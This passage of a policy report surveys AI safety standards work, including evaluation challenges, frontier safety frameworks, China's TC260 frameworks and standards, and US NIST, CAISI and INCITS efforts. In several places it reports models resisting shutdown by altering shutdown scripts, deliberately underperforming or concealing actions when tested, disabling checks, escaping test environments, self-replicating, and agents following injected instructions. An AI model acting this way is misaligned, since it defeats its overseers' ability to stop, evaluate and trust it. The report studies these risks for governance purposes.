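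Elicitation is especially difficult to standardise. If a standard fixes one prompt for every model, laboratories can easily repeat the test, but the test will underestimate the capabilities of models that respond badly to that prompt. If the standard lets testers find the best prompt for each model, a more skilful laboratory may fail a model that another laboratory passed. The network's guidance keeps the scoring the same for all models and lets the prompts vary with the purpose of the evaluation. This is sensible for research, but a company whose model failed would want to know why a competitor's model was tested with a different prompt.

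Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Evaluators can count the cases where a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, but measuring suspicion that goes unmentioned is an open research problem. Such suspicion could invalidate a shutdown test, since a model that resisted only when it took the situation to be real could pass every time. Models also cheat on tests of ability, for example by looking up answers online or disabling the checks on their work.

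Tests also become less useful over time. A test is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test of dangerous knowledge, the test can't show that the model is safe, or how much more dangerous the next one is. Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the training data. According to PYMNTS, an evaluation programme that NIST launched in July 2026 uses blind test data, which models can't have seen in advance, though it starts with models that process images and text. Secrecy makes the score more trustworthy but harder to contest, because a developer that fails can't check the questions for mistakes.

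The International Network leaves the hardest parts of testing for later. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that the Network's document is its first on best practice. The document deals mainly with automated tests of ability and excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, adversarial tests of safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It also leaves agents largely to other guidance. A test of whether an agent spontaneously resists shutdown involves both agents and tendencies, and setting its pass mark requires interpreting results.

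### Why committees write process requirements

The law behind a standard may give the committee little detail to work from. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It doesn't specify which disturbances a system must withstand or how often it may fail. One laboratory could pass a recruitment system after testing it with spelling mistakes, while another could fail the same system after attacking it deliberately, and both could defend their reading of "appropriate". The Act mostly leaves it to standards writers to add the numbers that would make the requirement testable.

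Committees often respond by regulating what the developer does instead of how the model performs. A process requirement might oblige a company to assess the risk of shutdown resistance, assign someone to manage it, test for it before release and keep the records. Members who would never agree on a threshold of 0.3% or 1% can usually agree on a requirement like this. An auditor can check compliance without access to the model, and the committee doesn't have to rewrite the requirement when a new model comes out.

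Even GB/T 45654, which contains many percentages, assesses hard-to-measure properties by checking what the provider does about them. For hidden backdoors, an assessor reviews technical plans and training records for evidence that the provider looks for backdoors and handles what it finds, but the appendix doesn't require the assessor to search for any. For accuracy, the assessor checks whether the provider has technical measures to improve it, and the standard sets no minimum.

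NIST has also tried to standardise how organisations design tests, while letting them choose different tests. Its draft AI 200-2, the "TEVV-Athlon" framework of August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Tailored tests should be more valid, because a hospital and a bank can each test what matters to them. But the results of different tests are hard to compare, which makes them less useful to a regulator that wants one rule for all frontier developers.

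### Company frameworks against risk management standards

Frontier developers have their own process documents, called frontier safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., October 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. It mainly uses ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI. It also draws on standards for safety and medical devices, but leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard covers much more of an organisation than its risk management.

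The frameworks were more specific about frontier AI. They named particular dangers and set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must take further precautions. Some included outside testing and channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards rarely or never cover. However, the frameworks often didn't define risk, justify their thresholds, or explain how a test result related to the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might promise stronger security once a model could help a novice make a weapon, without explaining why that was the right point to act.

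The standards had roughly the opposite strengths. They ask an organisation to justify its criteria, look for risks systematically and check whether its precautions work. They also separate the managers who handle a risk from the people who oversee them. But they are abstract, they weren't written with frontier AI in mind, and committees update them slowly. Ziosi and colleagues recommended that future standards combine both sets of strengths. Developers would have to link each threshold to likelihood and severity and decide in advance how they might respond to a bad result, such as by strengthening precautions, delaying release or halting development.

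A second study from 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), quantified the gaps. It scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, the study's "peer ceiling".

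| Part of risk management | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment (precautions) | 54% | 21% |
| Identification | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% |

The ceiling is highest for governance, where companies can copy arrangements from other industries, and lowest for analysis and evaluation, which depends most on measurement. A committee could therefore write a fairly demanding governance standard from commitments that at least one developer has already made. It would find much less to copy on acceptable levels of risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. For loss of control, they typically described research directions rather than the precautions the researchers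 wanted.

These scores measure companies' written policies rather than the safety of their models, so a careful company with a short policy would score below a careless one with a thorough policy. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledged that scoring involves judgment. They took their criteria largely from earlier work that three of them, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, had helped write. Campos also contributed to the Oxford memo, so the two studies are not fully independent. A company might also fairly object that nuclear power is the wrong comparison. The finding about vague wording depends less on the choice of criteria. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and auditors cannot check whether a company has kept a promise to consider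 something.

### Process standards and the charge of certifying paperwork

Process standards have advantages besides convenience. A test finds only what its designers thought to look for, while a process standard can require a company to search for dangers that nobody has listed. The low scores for unknown risks suggest that such a requirement would change what developers promise. A process is also harder to game than a test, which developers can train a model to pass. It also leaves records that investigators can use after an accident to find out who knew about a problem and who decided to release the model anyway.

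Critics reply that auditors end up certifying paperwork. A contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warns that an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. If the standard in the shutdown example requires only a test, a record and a decision, a developer could find that its model interfered in 20% of runs, record the result, have an executive accept the risk and release the model while still complying.

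Older safety-critical industries don't rely on process alone. Princeton University researchers pointed out to NIST that aircraft systems must meet specific reliability targets before they enter service, and that the targets depend on how serious a failure would be. But engineers can estimate how often a valve or a sensor fails from long experience with similar parts. Frontier developers have no comparable record for shutdown resistance, and a target that nobody can measure would only produce more paperwork. For now, the critics are probably right about what process standards fail to prove, but committees can't simply replace those standards with performance tests.

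A committee can still make process requirements harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. It can require developers to set a numerical limit before testing, have an outside laboratory run the tests, publish the result and follow a stated plan if the model exceeds the limit. California's SB-53 already allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical limit would make violations easier to identify, though the developer could still choose a lenient one. If the standard also fixed the unit, such as failures per 1,000 stop commands in a given type of environment, customers and regulators could see which developer's limit was the loosest.

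## China: TC260 and the path from risk framework to national standard

Chinese companies already face numerical thresholds when they open a chatbot to the public. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023, a company must assess the security of any generative AI service that could shape public opinion, and file with the regulator. TC260 wrote the test for that assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, with its 90% pass mark. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that files with a score of 85% gives officials an easy reason to reject the filing. *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide from the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, describes the thresholds as ones a service "must meet".

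The filing requirement applies to public services, so much of frontier development falls outside it. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, Chinese legal scholars and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote in *Science* that the country's rules focus on service providers and exempt scientific research and the open release of models. A developer could use a dangerous model internally, or publish its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), without filing any test results. The scholars and company staff suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

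### How CAC and TC260 divide the work

CAC guides TC260, whose chairman is one of CAC's deputy directors. TC260 publishes a non-binding risk framework that lists the dangers of AI and pairs them with precautions, and its working groups then write standards on parts of the framework. CAC later reviews what companies file. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary from September 2025, argues that CAC had become cautious about new binding rules and was instead keeping its influence through TC260's annual updates.

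The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is voluntary, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. CAC's institutions do much of the drafting. Its network emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, organised work on the 2025 version. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters of the 2026 version.

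In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the academy outlined three expected layers of checks, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. In the same article, Wang Zhiwei of the data centre acknowledged that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safeguards.

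WG9, the working group for AI, is the newest part of this system. TC260 set it up at a meeting in Zhuhai that began on 31 March 2026, and asked it to survey existing AI standards, propose an overall plan and write new standards. Its chairman, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which is state-backed and runs its own tests for frontier risks.

### Three frameworks in two years

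TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and updated it in September 2025 and September 2026, each time during China's national cybersecurity week. The versions differ a good deal on frontier risks.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An extreme scenario in which AI becomes self-aware | Human control as a principle, with circuit breakers for emergencies | Reported cases of models refusing shutdown and hiding abilities |
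| Weapons misuse | Malicious users obtaining nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge | Terrorists retrieving such knowledge through AI systems | Attackers building and spreading autonomous cyberweapons |
| Open-weight models | No separate treatment | Flaws spreading to derived models; criminals training malicious ones | Users removing safeguards; developers unable to repair every copy |
| Agents | No separate category | One reason for the update | A risk category and an appendix |

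In Version 2.0, TC260 began treating loss of control as a risk developers could plan for rather than as speculation. It recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that systems have "one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", China Daily reported. TC260 also advised developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training.

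Its advice on open-weight models was much thinner. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, considered version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from these models, but found its proposed remedy unsatisfying. TC260 only recommended better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which would do little to stop a criminal from deliberately retraining a model to be harmful.

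TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026. In the preface, TC260 raises the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate, beyond what people can predict or control. The framework's principles include a commitment to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is a cautious call for shared rules, since a government can study norms without accepting any.

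The most striking passage for frontier safety is a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", where TC260 cites industry reports of models that kept working after a shutdown command by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models reportedly recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation. Some reportedly broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to interrupt a model and the validity of safety evaluations. It has thus officially described the hazard that the shutdown test in the previous section addresses, but it hasn't yet defined resistance to shutdown, chosen a measure or set a pass mark.

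TC260 treats agents mainly as a computer security problem. The main text sorts their risks into four groups: misuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. For example, an attacker might plant false information in an agent's long-term memory so that it makes bad decisions weeks later. TC260 also added a risk management framework for agents as an appendix, which at nine pages in the Chinese text is the longest of the three. A second box covers agents that start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, a risk closer to loss of control.

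Developers and regulators are supposed to match precautions to a risk grade, which depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. A model that helps with homework would presumably get a lower grade than the same model running a power grid. This works well for ordinary products but less well for a frontier model that its developer has not yet released, because the model has no users and no fixed application. Its grade would then depend mostly on its intelligence, which is the hardest of the three factors to measure.

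Some of the text is openly political. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain, and lists the resulting shortages among AI's inherent safety risks, alongside backdoors in chips. The target is plainly the United States, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. By late October, Concordia AI was analysing China's own new AI export controls. TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders can't audit their safeguards. This criticism is fair, but it also suits China, whose leading developers release many models with open weights.

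The timing was also political. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that on the day TC260 released version 3.0, China's foreign ministry rebuked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an essay that presented AI as a race between democracies and authoritarian states. The box on shutdown remains useful, but American officials could hardly endorse the whole framework, because they would also be endorsing a complaint about their own trade policy.

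### What has become a standard

TC260 started planning standards soon after version 1.0. From 26 January to 21 February 2025 it consulted on a draft "AI Safety Standards System", a map of 24 existing and future standards. The map included standards on cyberattack misuse and plans for work on loss of control, alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend), safety benchmarks and agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). One planned document, an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", was meant to address loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

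The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, moved much faster. It became mandatory on 1 September 2025, less than a year after version 1.0 of the framework appeared. It requires visible or audible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. These help people recognise deepfakes and help authorities trace their source. They do not affect whether a model would resist shutdown or explain how to make a nerve agent.

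TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies show how a frontier risk covered in a framework can be left out of a more practical document. TC260 released them on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the framework. They cover three kinds of incident, involving harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and rank each on four levels by the importance of the affected services or data, business losses and social harm. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is on the second highest. Companies have to prepare response teams, run drills and report significant incidents to regulators. Concordia AI found nothing in the guidelines on dangerous misuse or loss of control, apart from brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks. If a company's agent disabled its own shutdown script, the company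 could report the incident, but it wouldn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

Risk grading has carried over from the framework more fully. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard, and by April 2026 WG9 had a draft for comment. China Briefing's *China’s draft standard on AI application security classification* describes five security levels, from low to "extraordinarily major", and five areas of risk, including the physical world and human cognition. The highest applicable level decides the overall grade, so good results in four areas can't offset a major danger in the fifth. Like the framework, the draft grades applications rather than models.

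SESEC (2026) lists the projects that WG9 discussed that April. Most concern everyday uses, such as government chatbots, code generation, training data, services for minors and the detection of AI-generated content. None of the titles mentions loss of control, weapons or frontier models, and the guardrails guide is not on the list. On 12 and 13 May WG9 met again in Shanghai, where more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The two meetings were six weeks apart, so many of the 16 were probably on the April list.

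| Document | Status | Closest link to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| GB 45438-2025, content labelling | Mandatory since September 2025 | None |
| Emergency response guidelines | Released September 2025, not a national standard | AI-driven cyberattacks |
| GB/T 45654-2025, generative AI services | Recommended, in force since November 2025 | Weapons instructions, if they count as a national security risk |
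| Grading of AI applications | Draft for comment in April 2026 | Severity levels, but for applications |
| Security of agent applications | Planned mandatory standard, in draft in April 2026 | Human intervention and emergency shutdown |
| Human-like AI services | Planned mandatory standard, approval expected in April 2027 | None |
| Guardrails guide | Proposed in January 2025, not on WG9's April 2026 list | Loss of control |

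The agent standard is the most relevant to frontier safety. CAC proposed it, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, leads the drafting. It would cover agents on phones and computers or in the cloud, from design to maintenance. SESEC reported that participants doubted the definition of an agent and argued that the technology was too immature for binding rules. Nothing in SESEC's description suggests that a laboratory would have to test whether an agent interferes with its own shutdown. A company could comply by providing an emergency switch, even if a more capable agent would learn to get around it.

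TC260 has several other projects on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that TC260's 2026 work plan made agent safety one of six priorities for AI standards. A TC260 report covered in the same newsletter proposed eight new standards, including one on agent security testing, and marked six as priorities for the next one to two years. The report focuses mostly on data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread from one agent to another, but it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Another working group, WG8, is considering rules on how agents process data, which might require two people to verify an agent's action before it goes ahead in high-impact uses such as critical infrastructure. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, added to the urgency, and TC260 drafted a practice guide on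 using such agents securely.

A mandatory frontier standard would also need a legal basis for enforcement. In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, promising better risk monitoring and safety oversight. But the article creates no new obligations for developers, so CAC would probably need further rules before it could enforce a test for loss of control.

### The committee that mirrors SC 42

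SAC/TC28/SC42, China's mirror committee for SC 42, also writes domestic standards. It works separately from TC260 and has closer ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) than to CAC. SESEC reported that an MIIT official at the committee's December 2025 meeting asked for standards that would support industrial development and the government's "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy.

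Its main standard on risk is GB/T 46347-2025, which the national standards authority published on 5 October 2025. Assessors use it to grade how well an organisation manages AI risk, scoring six abilities (planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review) and placing the organisation on a scale from "initial" to "optimisation". The standard draws on TC260's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, which Europe has also adopted, so a company could use much of the same paperwork in both markets.

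This standard is also voluntary, but SESEC expects it to become a practical condition of market access (*SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates*, 2026). CESI, the committee's secretariat, has announced pilot assessments in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry. If state banks then require a grade from their suppliers, those suppliers will have to be assessed even if no regulator orders it.

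The core risks SESEC lists include algorithmic discrimination, biased data, invasions of privacy, deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. They do not include loss of control or weapons. A frontier developer could presumably earn the top grade by managing the listed risks very well, without testing whether its model resists shutdown.

Much of the committee's other work has little to do with safety. In April 2026 its members reviewed ten drafts on chips and computing, several of which would help chips from different manufacturers train or run a single model together. That is useful to a country that can't freely buy the best American chips. Participants overwhelmingly rejected one draft because its requirements exceeded what many major chip producers could do. The stated goal in a national guide to AI standards, translated by Georgetown University's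 research centre CSET, is "seizing the development opportunities in the AI industry".

MIIT also set up its own standards committee in December 2024. In a draft plan from March 2025, the committee proposed industry standards on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), risk classification and agents, to be ready within two to three years. These would rank below national standards, but they could cover frontier topics before WG9 does.

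### How far frontier risk has entered Chinese standards

The optimistic case rests mainly on how quickly TC260 has moved. Within two years its treatment of loss of control went from a remark about self-aware AI to specific accounts of models disabling shutdown scripts. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and the labelling rules support that expectation. The agent standard already includes emergency shutdown, and WG9's chairman knows the subject well, having co-written the technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

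Sceptics can point to TC260's finished work, in which the binding standard concerns labels and the test with pass marks mostly concerns content, including political content. Sheehan and Singer themselves regard control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules and don't expect that to change. Not all Chinese experts think loss of control is urgent, either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

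A less political explanation is that TC260 may simply have started with what it could test. Graders can read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it insults a national hero, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an agent would resist shutdown. This explains only part of the gap, because Chinese laboratories have already tried to measure frontier risks. Researchers at the Shanghai laboratory put agents in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half of the 21 models they tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. In 2026 a state-backed testing institution also expanded its AI safety benchmark to cover frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports. WG9 could draw on this work if CAC wanted a standard on frontier risks.

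For now, the sceptics are right about the standards in force, but the optimists have a reasonable case about the drafts. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that the Chinese government had opened frontier safety for discussion but had not decided its position. The agent standard will probably be the first sign of what it decides. WG9 would need to add only a short clause requiring laboratories to check whether an agent interferes with its emergency shutdown, but it would also have to decide how many failures to allow.

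## The United States: NIST, its AI testing centre and the INCITS frontier AI project

In the United States, NIST develops measurements and writes voluntary guidance, private committees write standards, and legislators, regulators and government buyers decide whether to refer to NIST's work or the committees' standards. No American agency has both of the powers over AI that CAC has in China, where it guides the committee that writes a test and later reviews the results that companies file. For example, NIST scientists might work out how to count a model's attempts to evade a stop command in a shutdown test. An INCITS committee could turn their method into a standard, and a state could require developers to disclose whether they use it, but none of these bodies could force the others to act.

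NIST describes this as a "private sector-led approach". ANSI, which oversees it, is a private nonprofit whose members include businesses, government agencies, and consumer and labour groups, according to ANSI (2026). Within NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure trustworthy AI and contributes to general AI standards, while the testing centre evaluates frontier models, especially for dangers to national security.

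### From the AI Risk Management Framework to CAISSI

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for it. The framework groups an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital using it would decide who is responsible for an AI system, work out whom the system could harm, measure those harms and act on the results. NIST suggested actions but set no pass marks. In 2024 it added a profile for generative AI, which lists help with chemical and biological weapons among 12 risks but also sets no pass marks.

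Frontier testing began with the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at NIST in late 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A month later the White House released an AI Action Plan with more than 25 actions for NIST, including removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework. In March 2026 NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work.

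The centre's official name on NIST's website is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name reflects President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" (SI) over "artificial intelligence", though the new term covers the same systems. On 29 September 2026 he issued an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which NASA cites in a notice added to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). NIST revised its main AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day.

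CAISI's mandate makes it the industry's main government contact for testing. It negotiates voluntary agreements with developers, assesses foreign models, helps write guidelines and assists industry with voluntary standards. It also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples do not include loss of control. Staff could reasonably argue that reports of models escaping test environments make it a demonstrable risk, but a director who disagreed could leave it out.

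CAISI also has to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Chinese delegates would therefore have some reason to ask whether an American proposal served safety or market share, and American delegates could ask the same about TC260's complaints over export controls.

The centre's agreements with frontier laboratories give its staff access to models and let them share results with developers in confidence. Developers also waive the terms of service that would forbid staff from trying to defeat a model's safeguards. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but it may also prevent standards committees from ever seeing the most useful results. The centre chairs a task force on national security testing whose members include the National Security Agency and the departments of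 energy and homeland security.

Some of its methods could help a committee directly. To test whether attackers could hijack an agent, staff built an imitation of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a system that repeatedly alters attacks and keeps the most effective ones, which measures how much effort it takes to break a model. Fixed security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt. A standard could therefore specify how much effort a laboratory must put into attacking a model before it reports that no attack worked.

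The centre's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Its leadership has been unstable. One director lasted only days in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

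Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration was planning in October to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

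Congress had already begun asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre has still issued guidance under its new name, including practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation and the November draft on uplift studies. But a committee choosing between two tests would also want results from running them on real models.

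In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the funding "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

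### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes the initiative mainly as a way to promote adoption, since companies will hesitate to use agents they can't trust or that don't work with other software.

The initiative has three pillars. In the first, NIST supports industry-led standards by holding technical meetings and looking for gaps in existing standards, and works with other agencies to keep American leadership in international bodies. The second covers open protocols, the shared rules agents use to exchange information with other systems. The National Science Foundation funds open-source work in this area, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The third is research into agents' security and identity,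 such as how a bank could confirm whose agent is asking for a transfer.

NIST asked for comments on two documents. The first, a request for information on agent security, was open until 9 March and covered new kinds of attack, human oversight, testing and the logging of agents' actions. The second, a concept paper on identity and permissions, was open until 2 April. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), it could lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing login and access standards to agents. The centre also planned listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors.

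The security request drew about 400 replies. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) identifies indirect prompt injection as the threat that worried respondents most. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads the page or email follows them. A filing involving Georgetown's CSET cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. Several respondents, including the security company CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wanted at least one layer of protection that sits outside the model and always enforces the same rules.

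Such a layer would suit a standards committee well. If ordinary software blocks every payment above $500, a laboratory can try 10,000 larger payments and check that none goes through, without needing to know why an agent would attempt them. An external emergency stop is easier to test for the same reason. But the test would show only that the stop withstood the laboratory's attempts, and a more capable agent might find another way around it.

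The initiative has so far produced more consultation than standards. By late March NIST had held a workshop on classifying the tools that agents use and was preparing guidelines on agent security. In early December, the publications on NIST's AI news list did not include those guidelines.

### Zero drafts

Standards work starts slowly when a committee has a title but no text, so NIST's zero drafts project gives the committee a draft to start from. Anyone can comment on the draft before the committee receives it, and the committee can then change or reject it. A small university group could comment by email without joining the committee or attending years of meetings.

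NIST first presented the idea of "Zero Drafts" in September 2024 and launched the pilot in March 2025. It planned to release concept papers through the summer of 2025, according to CADE's *NIST launches AI standards ‘Zero Drafts’ pilot project*. The topics included AI testing and documentation of models and datasets. ANSI (2025) describes two others, terminology and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content. By March 2026 NIST had published outlines of the drafts on testing and documentation, but not their full text. This is slow progress for a year, though comments on the outlines may prevent arguments in the committee later.

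Whoever writes the first draft has considerable influence, even without a vote. If NIST's testing draft defined evaluation as measuring what a model can do, members who also wanted to test what it tends to do would have to persuade the committee to widen the definition. The US government has openly political reasons to use this influence. In its slides, NIST links the project to the Action Plan's instruction to "vigorously advocate" for international approaches that promote innovation.

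### INCITS 594202x

INCITS 594202x, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, is the clearest attempt so far to write a consensus standard specifically for frontier AI. The "202x" is a placeholder for the year of publication. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, ANSI's call for participants of 16 June 2026, describes the scope as the most advanced general-purpose AI systems and the full cycle of managing their risks. ANSI gives advanced cybersecurity and biological threats as examples. It doesn't mention loss of control, although the wording could cover it.

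In June 2026, INCITS had approved the project, but the committee still had to draft the standard, consult the public, vote and deal with objections. ANSI (2026) had called it a "newly approved standards project" in May, and in June was still inviting people to help write the text. The draft agenda for ANSI's July conference, *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), could mislead readers because it refers to a "newly approved framework", which sounds like a finished document.

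ANSI didn't name the project's proposer in its call for participants, but the Frontier Model Forum has been prominent in promoting it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement and moderated the July panel on it, which also included people from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley.

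The Frontier Model Forum had already studied much of the subject. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) argues that developers' frameworks differ from ordinary risk management because they must prepare for capabilities and risks that haven't yet emerged.

ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that conference participants discussed how to assess risks that have no track record. One answer was threat modelling and capability thresholds. For a biological weapon, experts might list the steps an attacker must take, decide which step stops most people, and set a threshold at the point where a model helps a novice past that step. A laboratory can then test for that ability without knowing how often attacks occur. But if the experts choose the wrong step, a model could pass the test and still be dangerous.

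Speakers also considered how to write requirements abstract enough to last. INCITS will find it hard to make such requirements testable. A requirement to prevent "serious assistance" with weapons could remain applicable through several generations of models, but two laboratories might interpret it very differently. A third subject was how to check systems that change after release, since an auditor's certificate for one version of a model proves little about the next.

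According to the conference agenda, the framework draws on risk management processes that leading developers have published. This gives the committee a practical starting point, and Ziosi and colleagues also wanted future standards to use developers' thresholds. But the committee may also copy the weak parts, including the vague promises that Stelling and colleagues criticised. If the standard only required a company to "consider" a pause, the company could comply by discussing one and then continuing as before.

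It is unclear whether INCITS intends the standard for SC 42. Under its own procedures for American National Standards, NIST (2025) must state in its first public notice if it plans to offer a text to ISO and IEC. ANSI mentioned no such plan for 594202x in its call for participants. The route to SC 42 would be short, because the INCITS AI committee is also the US mirror committee for SC 42 and its experts already work on international projects, such as a report on beneficial AI, according to INCITS's *Standards Activity for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The United States would still need the P-members to vote to start the project.

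### What could give these texts force

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The scheme centres on cybersecurity, and the order rejects mandatory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP).

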